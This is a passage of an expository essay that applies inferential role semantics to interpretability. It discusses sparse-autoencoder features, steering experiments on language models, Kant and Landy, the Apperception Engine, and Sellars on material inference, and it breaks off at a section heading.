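# Inferential role semantics for neural network features and distributed representations

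## Features, distributed representations and the question of what they mean

Inferential role semantics is a family of theories on which a word, thought or other symbol gets its meaning from its role in reasoning: what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example of the word "brother". Understanding the word means being ready to infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother". On these theories, someone who could make none of these inferences would lack the concept, even if they reliably said "brother" whenever they saw one. The term "conceptual role semantics" often refers to a broader version that also counts perception and action as part of the role.

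Philosophers developed inferential role semantics for people and their languages, but artificial neural networks raise a similar question about meaning. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, identify components called features and give them labels such as "French text" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". An inferentialist would justify such a label by the feature's connections with other features and with the network's output. Whether this can work is an open question, partly because a single meaning is rarely confined to one place in a network.

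### Units, activation vectors and directions

A neural network consists of simple computing elements, called units or neurons, arranged in a series of layers. Each unit holds one number at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a unit computes its number from the numbers of the units that feed into it, and the strengths of the connections, called weights, determine the resulting pattern. Training sets the weights. The numbers in a layer's units for a given input form that layer's activation vector. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes an activation vector for each token at each layer, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

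The obvious way to represent several things in such a system is to give each its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation and contrasted it with schemes that have no such one-to-one match. In a distributed representation a pattern over many units carries each content, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Suppose a layer has four units and has to register four things about a passage:

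| The passage | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| is in French | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| is about law | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (½, ½, −½, −½) |
| contains dialogue | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (½, −½, ½, −½) |
| asks a question | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (½, −½, −½, ½) |

Each entry in the right-hand column is a direction, a fixed pattern across units. In the activations for a French statute, French might have strength 4 and law strength 2. Four times the French pattern plus twice the law pattern gives the activation vector (3, 3, 1, 1). Multiplying this vector by a feature's pattern entry by entry and adding the results recovers that feature's strength, which is ½ × (3 + 3 + 1 + 1) = 4 for French, 2 for law and 0 for dialogue. An English courtroom scene with law at 4 and dialogue at 2 has the vector (3, 1, −1, −3), and its French strength is 0. The first unit has the value 3 in both cases, so someone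 watching only that unit could not tell the French statute from the English trial, even though the activations of the whole layer clearly separate them.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Four units have room for only four directions at right angles to one another. A fifth content, say "is a recipe", has to overlap with the others. Suppose its direction is (1, 0, 0, 0). An English recipe at strength 4 then produces (4, 0, 0, 0), which measures 2 along the French direction even though the passage has no French in it. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are units, which causes this sort of interference. The interference is smaller in large layers, which have room for many directions nearly at right angles, and smaller still if only a few features are active at once. Superposition in real language models remains a hypothesis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress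 in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Single units do often respond to several unrelated things, as superposition would predict, but the survey cites work by Lecomte and others in which such mixed units arose even though the network had enough units to give each feature its own.

If superposition holds, the useful directions are hidden, and researchers commonly look for them with a sparse autoencoder. This second network takes activation vectors from the first and learns to rewrite each as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Training penalises both the squared difference between the original and rebuilt vectors and the sum of the strengths of the directions used. The four-unit example shows why the second penalty matters. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) equals the recipe direction at strength 4, but it also equals French, law, dialogue and question together, each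 at strength 2. The strengths total 4 in the first sum and 8 in the second, so training favours the single feature. This preference comes from the method, and a second training run can return a different list. Real models are also much larger. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked with Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries, and with autoencoders that list 16,384 features per layer, identified only by number.

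A feature's activity on ordinary text shows what occurs alongside it. To learn what the feature does, researchers intervene by changing an internal state directly and observing what changes downstream. They may remove a feature, copy in its value from another input, or steer, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation vector. Adding the French direction at strength 4 to the courtroom scene's vector gives (5, 3, 1, −1). Its measure along French is now 4, and its measures along law and dialogue are unchanged. In real networks, directions overlap, so an intervention on one feature usually changes the measures of others too.

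### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is ambiguous. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known interpretability papers. In one paper, features are first things inside the network, connected to each other by weights, and a few pages later they are properties of dogs, such as heads. Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal item that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. In the example above, the pattern (½, ½, ½, ½) is a vehicle and *that the passage is in French* is its content. It is safest to use "feature" only for the vehicle.

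There are two separate questions to ask of any network. The first is where and in what form it represents something, whether in single units, in directions or in more complicated shapes. The second is what it represents. A vision model might represent dogs, or only fluffy-looking things, and a complete map of its directions would not by itself settle which. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists the candidates for what makes a content the right one: a vehicle's relation to inputs, to outputs, to training examples, or to other vehicles. Inferential role semantics emphasizes the relation to other vehicles.

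### Three ways to label a feature

Most labels in use are input labels, which describe the text that activates a feature. To produce one, a program runs the network over a large body of text and collects the passages on which the feature is most active. A language model then writes a short description of what those passages share. The description passes if new sentences written to fit it activate the feature more than neutral sentences do.

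A world label names what the feature stands for outside the network. It can differ from the input label because it allows for mistakes. If a feature is active on cats and on the occasional fox at dusk, an accurate input label has to mention the fox, but the world label can be "cat", with the fox counted as an error. Using that world label requires an explanation of why the fox is a mistake and not part of the feature's content.

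A consequence label describes what a feature's activation causes later in the network. Experiments show that one state causes another, but whether this counts as inference needs a separate argument. In practice, researchers usually look at which output tokens a feature makes more likely, which leaves out most of the effects that features have on one another.

A feature for French can be given an input label or a consequence label. Chou and colleagues fed Gemma-2 models 1,000 English sentences and their translations, and at each layer picked the three features whose activity differed most between the two languages. An input label for the French ones would be "French text". They then gave the larger model, Gemma-2-9B, 500 English prompts and had it continue each one with one of these features raised by the average difference between French and English. With the best-performing feature, an automatic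 language classifier judged 85.2% of the continuations to be French. For example, the model continued "Artificial intelligence is important because" with "c'est le futur". A consequence label for that feature would be "write French next". *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes a similar shift in a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, though the text was sometimes worse.

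On an ordinary French page, the labels "French text" and "write French next" apply together, because French text is nearly always followed by more French. In the intervention, the prompt contains no French but the output is French. This does not show that "write French next" is the right label, because a system that wrongly registered its input as French would also continue in French. An inferentialist need not choose between the labels, since being activated by French and leading to French would be two parts of one role. But some features have only the first part. When Chou and colleagues steered in early layers, using features they had picked in the same way, the output hardly changed.

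*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports a manual comparison of input and output labels for 100 features from Gemma-2. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23 they covered different aspects that made sense in combination, for another 23 the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for 13 there was no clear relation. The output labels came from matching each feature's direction against the model's vocabulary, not from steering, so the count is only indirect evidence about effects. The paper also describes a feature whose labels differ more than in the French example. It is active on sentences about business competition and promotes words to do with war. Together, the labels suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which neither would have revealed alone. *Circuit Insights* (2025)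 adds a smaller example, a feature active on "on" and certain verbs whose main effect is to produce phrases such as "based on".

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the split layer by layer, again in Gemma-2. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that best match its direction and used the list to compute two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear in the list. The output score measures how far steering raises the probability of a token in the list. Few features scored high on both. High input scores appeared in early layers and high output scores in late layers, while both scores were low in the middle layers.

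Arad and colleagues describe a feature in layer 8 that is active on the word "primary" but has an output score of almost zero, because steering with it does not make the model write "primary". Under strong steering, the model instead writes "school" over and over. This is a failure to steer for their purposes, but an inferentialist would find it more interesting than if the model had written "primary", since a word seldom follows from itself and "school" is the sort of thing that follows from "primary". A test that looks for a feature's own word in the output will miss consequences of this kind. The example is only a hint, though, because the text had already broken down at that steering strength.

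A feature's effects also depend on how strongly it is active, so a consequence label has to state that strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in a small Qwen model that had been labelled "AI self-disclaimer" on the basis of its top passages. The label refers to the stock phrases in which a chatbot explains that it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. At a moderate positive strength, the disclaimers gave way to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at twice that strength they disappeared. Only a minority of the philosophical samples were fully coherent, but a comparable feature in a Gemma model produced a clean switch to a collective "we". Effects at strengths well outside the normal range may be poor evidence of what the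 feature does in ordinary use.

### A weak thesis and a strong one

None of these experimenters set out to test a theory of meaning. Their results bear on two theses that are easy to run together.

The weak thesis is that a feature's role is evidence about what the feature means. This is compatible with something else fixing the meaning, such as correspondence with the world, just as a doctor can treat a rash as evidence of measles without taking the rash to be the disease. The weak thesis has fairly good support. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on both the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs it promotes generally did better than descriptions based on either alone, both at predicting what activates the feature and at predicting what it does. A sceptic may fairly reply that predicting a feature's behaviour is different from stating its meaning, but there still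 seems to be good reason to use both kinds of evidence when looking for the meaning.

On the strong thesis, a feature's role makes it the feature it is and gives it its meaning. Nobody appears to have defended this in print for the features that interpretability researchers study, so applying it to them extends the philosophers' theory. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, offers two refinements that also suit network features. First, a role includes the effects a state would have had in other circumstances, which researchers can test with interventions. Second, a role excludes causes and effects that have nothing to do with meaning. Block's example is a happy thought that strengthens the immune system. In a network, the repeated words produced by extreme steering may be such an effect.

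The strong thesis makes two claims, and one could accept the first without the second. The first is that role determines when two vehicles are of the same kind, so a direction in one network and a quite different direction in another would count as the same feature if their roles matched. The second is that role also determines what the vehicles mean. The main argument for the second claim starts from the observation that even simple devices can respond reliably to their surroundings. A thermostat responds reliably to temperature, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and nobody credits it with understanding. To grasp *red* one must also know that what is red is coloured and is not blue. By the same reasoning, a direction that was active on every French sentence and affected nothing else in the network would not mean *French*, however accurate its input label.

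The early-layer features of Chou and colleagues come close to that case, although a feature with little effect on the output language may still affect other features. On the weak thesis, they could mean the same thing as the late-layer features, but there would be less evidence of it. The strong thesis implies that their meanings differ if their roles do.

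## Kant's concepts as rules, and a program built on them

The idea that a concept is a kind of rule goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who later developed inferentialism into a theory of language, both drew on Kant. A small group of computer scientists and philosophers has also designed a computer program based on the *Critique*. One can observe how the program applies concepts with explicit inferential roles to actual data.

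Kant distinguished two kinds of representation. An intuition represents a single thing, or a single attribute of it at a particular time. Evans (2022) gives the example, in *The Apperception Engine*, of one jumper and the particular dirtiness of that jumper. A concept is general, and many intuitions can fall under it. Kant thought intuitions and concepts come from different capacities. The senses provide intuitions, and the understanding, which he called the "faculty of rules", provides concepts. He therefore rejected both the earlier empiricists' view that a concept is an intuition put to general use and the rationalists' view that an intuition is a very specific concept.

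A rule, in this sense, is a way of combining several representations. For Kant, thinking of three lines as a triangle means being aware that they are combined according to a rule that would always produce such a figure. Someone who saw the three lines but had no such rule could not think of them as a triangle.

### Landy's reading of Kant

This leaves open what kind of rule a concept is. It could be a set of instructions for drawing, or a short list of defining marks. In *Kant's Inferentialism*, Landy (2015) argues that it is a rule of inference, and that Kant came to this view by seeing what was wrong with David Hume's theory of the mind.

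For Hume, ideas are copies of sense impressions, and they represent things by resembling them. An idea of a triangle is itself triangular, and a perception of a stretch of time itself takes time. In general, if two parts of a mental picture stand in some relation, the picture represents two things in the world as standing in that relation. Rosenkoetter's review of *Kant's Inferentialism* explains Landy's objection to this view with a mental picture of two triangles of different sizes, side by side. The picture could represent that one triangle is larger than the other, or that they have the same shape. It contains both relations, and nothing in it determines which one the thought is about. Adding detail would not help, since each new detail adds more relations.

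Landy's solution, which he credits to Kant, is that one relation can represent a different one. Kant once made a similar point with musical notation, where placing one note above another represents a difference in pitch, although the written notes have no pitch. Sellars later called such relations counterpart relations. On Landy's reading, the counterpart relations of thought are inferential. The picture represents one triangle as larger if the thinker is ready to infer from it that the larger would cover the smaller, and to rule out that each would exactly cover the other. The concept *triangle* likewise licenses an inference from "this line is part of a triangle" to "two other lines meet its ends and also meet each other". This inference is material, meaning that it depends on what triangles are and not on logical form alone.

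Hume's theory helps little with neural networks, since an activation vector such as (3, 3, 1, 1) looks nothing like a French statute it might represent. A subtler likeness theory might say that similar contents have similar vectors, and the two-triangles argument is weaker against this version. But vectors can be similar in many ways at once, and a defender of the theory would have to explain which similarities count.

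Rosenkoetter finds Landy's proposal philosophically rich but doubts that Kant held it. His main objection concerns the power of judgment, a capacity that Kant added to the understanding. Kant described physicians, judges and statesmen who know all the relevant rules but cannot tell whether the case in front of them falls under one. Rosenkoetter argues that if concepts were only sets of inferential rules, more rules should solve this problem, but for Kant they would not. He also thinks that Landy's reading fits badly with Kant's view that a diagram helps to justify a geometric theorem. On Landy's account, the inferential rules alone would justify the theorem, and the diagram would be at most a psychological aid.

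The textual evidence is also thin in places. The remark about musical notation, which Landy relies on repeatedly, comes from a private note that scholars date to the 1750s, decades before the *Critique*. Rosenkoetter says Kant probably still believed then that all representation is fundamentally conceptual, so the note could mean something quite different.

Whatever Kant meant, the incompetent physician is a problem for any inferentialist, because a rule for moving from "this is measles" to "this is contagious" does not pick out the patients who have measles. Rosenkoetter also asks which inferences belong to a concept. If *triangle* consists of every true inference about triangles, then nobody fully has the concept, but if it consists of only some of them, the inferentialist has to say which ones.

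### A logic of must and may

Landy describes Kantian rules in general terms. Evans, Sergot and Stephenson give them an exact form in *Formalizing Kant's Rules*. They take Kant to be explaining how an agent can have thoughts about a world, true or false, in the first place. Rules that connected ready-made true-or-false statements would assume what he wanted to explain, so the rules in their logic connect mental acts, such as seeing stripes or hearing a buzz. These acts are neither true nor false; as Kant put it, the senses do not err because "they do not judge at all".

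The basic act is a subsumption, in which the agent places an intuition under a mark. A mark is a symbol that many agents can share, and Evans and colleagues say that it starts out with no meaning. Its meaning comes entirely from the rules that use it, which makes this an unusually pure version of inferential role semantics. A must-rule requires one subsumption given others, and a may-rule permits one. "All humans are mortal" becomes a must-rule that an agent who places something under *human* must also place it under *mortal*. "Some humans are uneducated" becomes a may-rule.

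One of their examples has three rules:

- If you are seeing yellow and black stripes and hearing a buzz, you may perceive a bee.
- If you are seeing yellow and black stripes and hearing a buzz, you may perceive a wasp.
- You must not count anything as both a bee and a wasp.

Suppose the agent is seeing the stripes and hearing the buzz. To find out what else it may do, we start with those two acts and apply every rule whose conditions they meet, adding one act at a time and keeping each combination. This produces four combinations: the original two acts alone, those acts with *bee*, with *wasp*, and with both. We then discard every combination that breaks a must-rule or a prohibition, which removes the one with both and leaves three. Nothing can break a may-rule, so may-rules only add options. If we add a rule that stripes and a buzz *must* lead to either *bee* or *wasp*, that also rules out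 the combination with neither. The agent then has to perceive one or the other, but the rules don't determine which.

The rules also don't determine which mark means *bee* and which means *wasp*, since swapping the two words throughout gives the same rules back. They establish that there are two marks and that they exclude each other. On a view that gives marks no meaning beyond their roles, the rest has to come from further rules, for example that only bees make honey, and those rules introduce marks that need roles of their own.

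Permissions do not always chain. Evans and colleagues imagine someone who may enter a naturist resort if they visit the south of France, and who may undress if they enter a naturist resort. It does not follow that they may undress if they visit the south of France. Their logic also blocks the step from "post the letter" to "post the letter or burn it". This step is harmless in ordinary logic, where "*p* or *q*" is true whenever *p* is, but with instructions it would make burning the letter one way to comply, although no rule mentioned burning. Evans and colleagues connect this with Kant's view that a movement counts as an action only if it is based on a rule.

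They define negation in terms of incompatibility, so an agent that knows which marks exclude one another has what it needs for "not". Suppose Jill can support at most one of three football clubs, Arsenal, Barnet and Chelsea. "Jill supports Barnet" is incompatible with "Jill supports Arsenal", but it is too specific to be the negation, because "Jill supports Chelsea" is also incompatible with her supporting Arsenal. The negation is the most general claim incompatible with her supporting Arsenal, and both "Jill supports Barnet" and "Jill supports Chelsea" imply it.

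On this account, a rule by itself is a procedure, which is neither true nor false. But it can *count as* a judgment in the right circumstances, just as saying "I do" counts as getting married in the right setting. When the agent's rules fit together into a single coherent picture of a world, the must-rule from *human* to *mortal* counts as the judgment that all humans are mortal, which can be true or false. In the same circumstances, a mark counts as a concept. Evans and colleagues place all of this below the level of conscious choice. A separate question about norms is whether a process at that level can really be subject to a "must" or only behaves as if it were.

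Their evidence that the logic is Kant's is that his table of judgment types, which critics have long dismissed as arbitrary, matches the natural ways of sorting rules in their system. This evidence is indirect, and they do not attempt a full defence of their interpretation.

### From sensor readings to a theory

The Apperception Engine is a program that looks for rules which fit together in this way. "Apperception" is an old philosophical term for bringing sensory information together into a unified whole. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, describe the program and illustrate it with two sensors, *a* and *b*, each of which is on or off at ten successive moments. Some readings are missing:

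| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor *a* | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| Sensor *b* | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

The task is to build a theory that generates a complete sequence matching every reading in the table. One such theory follows.

| Part of the theory | Content |
|---|---|
| Objects | the sensors *a* and *b* |
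| Predicates | *on*, *off*, three invented states *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, and a relation *r* |
| Rules within a moment | *p*₁ gives *on*; *p*₂ gives *on*; *p*₃ gives *off* |
| Rules from one moment to the next | *p*₁ leads to *p*₂; *p*₂ leads to *p*₃; *p*₃ leads to *p*₁ |
| Constraints | each sensor is exactly one of *on* and *off*; each is in exactly one of the three states; each has *r* to exactly one sensor |
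| Initial conditions | *a* is in *p*₂ and *b* is in *p*₁; *a* has *r* to *b*, and *b* has *r* to *a* |

Both sensors repeat the cycle on, on, off, and *b* is one step behind *a*. The theory therefore fills in the missing readings: both sensors are on at moment 1, *a* is off at moment 5, *b* is off at moment 9, and both are on at moment 10.

*p*₁ and *p*₂ never appear in the sensor readings, so they cannot have input labels in the ordinary sense. Their immediate effect does not distinguish them either, since both give *on*. Their roles do distinguish them, because *p*₁ comes after *off* and leads to another *on*, while *p*₂ leads to *off*. *p*₁ therefore amounts to "has just switched on", and *p*₂ to "is about to switch off". For an inferentialist, this is a very clear case of two vehicles that differ in content because they differ in role.

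Agreement with the readings is not enough. Evans and colleagues also require the theory to be unified, which they define by four conditions:

- Spatial unity: a chain of relations connects any two objects at every moment. (In the example, this is the only reason for having *r*.)
- Conceptual unity: every predicate appears in a constraint, so that it belongs to a group of mutually exclusive alternatives or, if it is a relation, picks out exactly one partner for each object.
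- Static unity: everything that is true at one moment is consistent with the constraints and includes all that follows by the rules within a moment.
- Temporal unity: rules that hold for all objects and at all times connect each moment to the next.

The program starts with small vocabularies and gradually adds invented predicates and objects. For each vocabulary, a solver searches for the smallest unified theory that agrees with the readings. A theory's size is the number of initial facts plus the number of simple statements in its rules. The theory above has four initial facts and six rules with two statements each, so its size is 16.

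### Why every predicate needs a rival

Conceptual unity is the condition that matters most to an inferentialist, because it ensures that every one-place predicate rules something out. The program needs it because facts persist by default. A sensor that is on stays on until something incompatible becomes true, so the theory doesn't have to list everything that stays the same. Without exclusions, no fact would lapse, and after a few moments each sensor would be on, off and in all three invented states at once. The constraint also guarantees that each sensor is in at least one of the alternative states, so every gap has a definite answer.

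So the program can use the predicate *on* only if it also has at least one predicate incompatible with *on*, a kind of structure that a thermostat lacks.

However, the engine does not discover all of these exclusions. Evans and colleagues consider a sensor that alternates between on and off, with no prior constraint connecting the two. The program could then invent a predicate *p* that excludes *on* and a predicate *q* that excludes *off*, and produce a theory in which the sensor is always both on and off. This theory fits every reading and satisfies the unity conditions, but it has no rules and is useless. To prevent it, the experimenters have to specify at the start that *on* excludes *off*. The engine invents the roles of its hidden predicates, but the experimenters supply part of the roles of the predicates that describe sensor readings.

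The unity conditions are also easier to meet than they look. Evans and colleagues prove that every input sequence has some unified theory by constructing a very bad one. It introduces a new predicate for each sensor at each moment, arranges these predicates in a list, and records the sensor's reading each time. Every predicate has exclusions and a place in a chain of rules, yet the theory has only memorised the data. A place in a connected system of rules is therefore not enough to make a predicate a useful concept. The program avoids theories like this one because it prefers simpler theories.

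The two-sensor sequence also shows how far roles can vary while predictions stay the same. A second theory replaces the hidden states with an unseen third sensor, arranges the three sensors in a ring, and has each one take its neighbour's value at every step. In a third theory, the sensors themselves move around three unseen cells, two black and one white, and a sensor is on whenever its cell is black. These theories score 12 and 17, and the program prefers lower scores, so it would choose the ring over the version with hidden states, but all three fill in the table identically. *On* follows from an internal state in the first, from a neighbour in the second and from a location in the third. If role fixes meaning, *on* means something slightly different in each, and someone could find out which meaning was in use only by examining the theory, because the sensors behave the same way in all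 three.

### How well it works

Evans and colleagues tested the program in five domains. They counted a task as solved only if every hidden value was correct.

| Domain | Task | Number of tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | Predict the next state of 11 cells in a ring, each of which changes according to its own value and its neighbours' | 256 | 97.3% |
| Rhythms and tunes | Predict the loudness of each drum or note | 30 | 73.3% |
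| Seek Whence | Continue a sequence of letters | 30 | 76.7% |
| Binding | Predict light and touch sensors that respond to the same cells | 20 | 85.0% |
| Occlusion | Work out where moving objects are while others hide them | 20 | 90.0% |

For the cellular automata, the program received only the 11 readings, without being told which cells were neighbours. It invented a relation that meant "is immediately to the right of". The letter sequences come from a set of puzzles by Douglas Hofstadter. One is b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b, b, d, b, b, e, b. The letters form groups of three, each with a b on either side of a letter that moves through the alphabet, but the five b's in a row make the pattern hard to see. Evans and colleagues describe the program's performance on these puzzles as human-level, citing earlier results from 25 students on a set called the "Blackburn dozen". They gave the program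 the order of the alphabet but no practice on other sequences.

In all seven of the automata that the program got wrong, and in three of the seven letter sequences that it missed, it found a unified theory that agreed with the data but did not predict the expected answer. With so little data, a coherent set of concepts can easily be the wrong one. In the other four sequences, the program ran out of time or memory.

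Evans and colleagues compared the engine with two trivial predictors, one that always gives the same value and one that repeats the previous moment, and with two kinds of neural network. They report that the engine did significantly better than the networks. This result is only weak evidence about neural networks in general. The simpler network had two hidden layers of 20 units each, and it had to learn each task from scratch using only that task's readings, which were at most 300 bits. The tasks also had no noise and followed exact rules, which suits a program that searches for such rules.

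The ablation tests are more relevant to inferentialism. Evans and colleagues switched off each unity condition in turn, and performance dropped noticeably each time. Exclusions and connections between predicates therefore help this program make correct predictions. But a defender of the weak thesis, on which inferential role is only evidence of meaning, can accept that they are useful in this way.

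The program is also limited in scale. Its theory of the nursery tune *Three Blind Mice* had 10 rules and 34 initial facts, which was large by the standards of the field. The number of cases the solver must consider grows exponentially with the number of variables in the rules. By comparison, the sparse autoencoders in the steering experiments have thousands of features for a single layer.

### Learning to perceive and to reason together

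The 2019 version of the program receives "*a* is on" as a finished statement, so the perceiving has already been done and the program never has to determine what counts as being on. Rosenkoetter found this gap in Landy's account, where rules connect subsumptions with one another but something else has to make the first subsumptions.

Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021), in *Making sense of raw input*, fill the gap with a neural network. They first extend the engine to accept uncertain input, such as "this sensor is red or orange". A network then turns raw data, such as an array of pixels, into statements of that kind. The network's weights are binary, meaning they can take only two values, so it can be written as part of a logic program. The weights and the rules of the theory then become unknowns in a single SAT problem, which involves finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula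 true. Most other attempts to combine networks with logic instead imitate logical reasoning inside a network.

Because the system solves for the network's weights and the rules together, the rules can influence how the network classifies an image. For example, a blurred digit could be a 3 or an 8, in a sequence that otherwise repeats 1, 2, 3. Reading it as a 3 allows a short theory, while reading it as an 8 requires extra rules, so the system favors weights that classify the image as a 3. Which images fall under a category then depends partly on what follows from belonging to it, as it should for an inferentialist who counts perception as part of a concept's role.

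Evans and colleagues tested the extended system in three domains. It continued sequences given as noisy images of handwritten digits. It learned the rules of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a grid, from noisy arrays of pixels. It also made sense of noisy, ambiguous data without being given the spatial layout that had produced them. They claim that it was the first system to learn explicit and provably correct rules for non-trivial games from raw pixels, and report that fewer than two dozen recorded games were enough.

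Evans regards the design as Kant's own compromise between empiricism and rationalism. He sees neural networks as the successors of empiricism and logic-based learning as the successor of rationalism. He acknowledges that he risks distorting Kant to fit a program. Where interpreters disagree about what an intuition is, he chooses the reading that gives the mind more to do, which he says is also the one he can see how to implement. The program's success is therefore poor evidence about what Kant believed, but better evidence that the theory is coherent. A working system can learn from pixels using concepts that have hardly any content beyond their roles.

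It is much weaker evidence about the features of ordinary trained networks. Even in the extended engine, the predicates get their roles from an explicit list of rules outside the perceptual network. Anyone can check whether *p*₁ leads to *p*₂ by reading the list. The network only supplies the statements to which the rules apply, and its units have no roles in the theory. A language model has no such list, so researchers would have to run experiments to find any rules its features follow.

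A language model also has no built-in requirement that its features exclude one another, whereas the engine never allows a sensor to be both on and off. Chou and colleagues added a French direction to the activation vectors for an English prompt, and nothing in the form of those vectors prevented signs of both languages from being present together. If *French* does rule out *English* in such a model, training must have produced the exclusion, and it should be visible in what the later layers do when both are active.

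## Sellars and Brandom on concepts as positions in a practice of reasoning

In the 1950s, Wilfrid Sellars argued that human speakers reason by rules, even though they do not work from a written list. He held that some of these rules concern subjects such as rain or colours, not just logical words such as "and" and "not", and that words get their meaning from the rules. Robert Brandom, his colleague for a time, rebuilt the theory around the responsibilities people take on when they make claims. Neither discussed the features that interpretability researchers study, so applying their views to features means extending those views.

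### Material inference

Sellars's *Inference and Meaning* (1953) begins with the inference "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet." On the standard view at the time, this is a shortened argument with a missing premise, "Whenever it rains the streets will be wet." With the premise restored, the conclusion follows by logic alone. Followers of Hume said that speakers who had no such premise in mind were not inferring anything and had only formed a habit of expecting wet streets after rain. On both accounts the only real rules of inference are logical ones, and the concepts *rain* and *street* contribute none.

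Sellars thought the appeal to habit was too easy, since its supporters rarely explained why logical inference is more than a habit. He argued against the missing premise using subjunctive conditionals, which are statements about what would happen or would have happened, such as "If I had released this piece of chalk, it would have fallen." He started with an example from logic, "If anything were red and square, it would be red." This expresses a rule that lets us infer from something's being red and square that it is red, rather than just reporting that all red and square things are in fact red. Sellars read the chalk sentence in the same way, as expressing a rule that lets us infer from the chalk's being released that it falls. This second rule is not a rule of logic, and a premise about what in fact always happens can't replace it, because such a premise covers only actual cases and nobody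 released this piece of chalk.

There can be a similar gap between two network features. Suppose that every passage about wine in some collection of text is in French, so that a wine feature and a French feature are always active together. This doesn't establish whether the next passage would be in French if it were about wine, or whether the wine feature would activate the French one in an English passage. An intervention can test whether one feature activates the other, but Sellars was talking about what a thinker may infer.

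Sellars acknowledged that the argument is limited, because subjunctive conditionals are dispensable. People whose language lacked them could still say that one sentence may be inferred from another. To show that material rules are essential to meaning, he also had to deal with words like "red", which seem to get their meaning from red things and not from inference. A rule telling learners to respond to red objects with the noise "red" could not supply the concept *red*, because they would already need that concept to recognise when the rule applies. Sellars concluded that learned responses to objects are necessary for applying a language to the world, but that even "red" gets its conceptual meaning from the rules connecting it with other expressions.

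### Entry, internal and exit moves

Sellars's theory still had to account for the response to red things. In 1953 he held that every rule is a rule for doing something, but he later had to modify this claim, as Brandom points out in his notes on *Inference and Meaning*. *Meaning as Functional Classification* (Sellars 1974) distinguishes two kinds of rule. An ought-to-do requires someone to act, while an ought-to-be only specifies how things should be. For example, one ought to feel sorrow for a bereaved friend, although feeling sorrow is not an action. Similarly, a child ought to respond to red things with "red". The child doesn't obey this rule, or even understand it at first. The parents understand it and do what is likely to make the child conform to it. The child learns only later to correct itself and other speakers.

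According to Sellars, every language involves three kinds of behaviour that people learn in this way:

- Entry moves go from the world into language. Someone sees a red table and says, or is disposed to say, "This table is red."
- Internal moves go from one piece of language to another, as in "Lightning, so shortly thunder."
- Exit moves go from language into action. Someone says "I will now raise my hand" and the hand goes up.

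For Sellars, the moves that speakers avoid matter even more than the ones they make. If Tom were seriously disposed to say "It is raining and it is not raining", we could not describe him as saying that it is not raining, only as making the noises. The Apperception Engine similarly requires every predicate to exclude something.

A language model has rough counterparts to Sellars's entry, internal and exit moves. Input tokens activate features, features activate or suppress one another, and some features change the probabilities of output tokens. The comparison is loose for entry and exit moves, because the model's input and output are usually text rather than perception and action. Still, labels based on inputs cover entry moves and labels based on steering cover mostly exit moves, while Sellars thought conceptual meaning came from the internal moves.

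Making an internal move does not require thinking about the rule that permits it. In Sellars's example, Jones thinks, "All men are mortal, so no non-mortals are men." Smith thinks that he is entitled to the sentence "All men are mortal" and therefore to "No non-mortals are men", and then states both. The same two sentences occur in the same order in each case, but only Jones has inferred one from the other, while Smith has reasoned about what he is allowed to say. If this is right, a network would not need to represent its own rules to follow them.

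But it would need to do something that counts as a move. Gauker (2025), in a chapter comparing Sellars with Donald Davidson, objects that Sellars never clearly explained what these moves and transitions are. This makes the theory difficult to apply to a network, where it is easy to find states that cause other states but hard to say which of these steps are moves in Sellars's sense.

### What "rot" means

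Sellars thinks we use the sentence "In German, 'rot' means red" to tell an English speaker that "rot" follows rules like those for the familiar word "red". German speakers say "rot" when they see ripe tomatoes, infer from it that a thing is coloured, and refuse to combine it with "ganz grün" ("wholly green"). "Red" has this role in English, so we use it as a sample of the role. Sellars doesn't think the sentence states a relation between "rot" and red things. He compares it with "In German, 'und' means and", which has the same form although there are no *and*s in the world for "und" to be related to.

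For Sellars, to say what an utterance means is to classify it by its function. He compares speaking with chess, in which putting a pawn on a square realises part of the pawn's function and is related to the rest of it. He also distinguishes the function from its vehicle, the sounds or marks that carry it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with the first explicit functionalist treatment of states such as belief, which defines these states by what they do.

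On this view, a researcher who labels a network feature "French text", for example, implies that the feature does in the network roughly what the phrase does in English, including its connections with *language*, *France* and *not German*. Examining the passages that activate the feature tests only a small part of that claim. If the researcher intends the label only to describe what activates the feature, it does not yet specify what the feature means.

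### The parrot and the person

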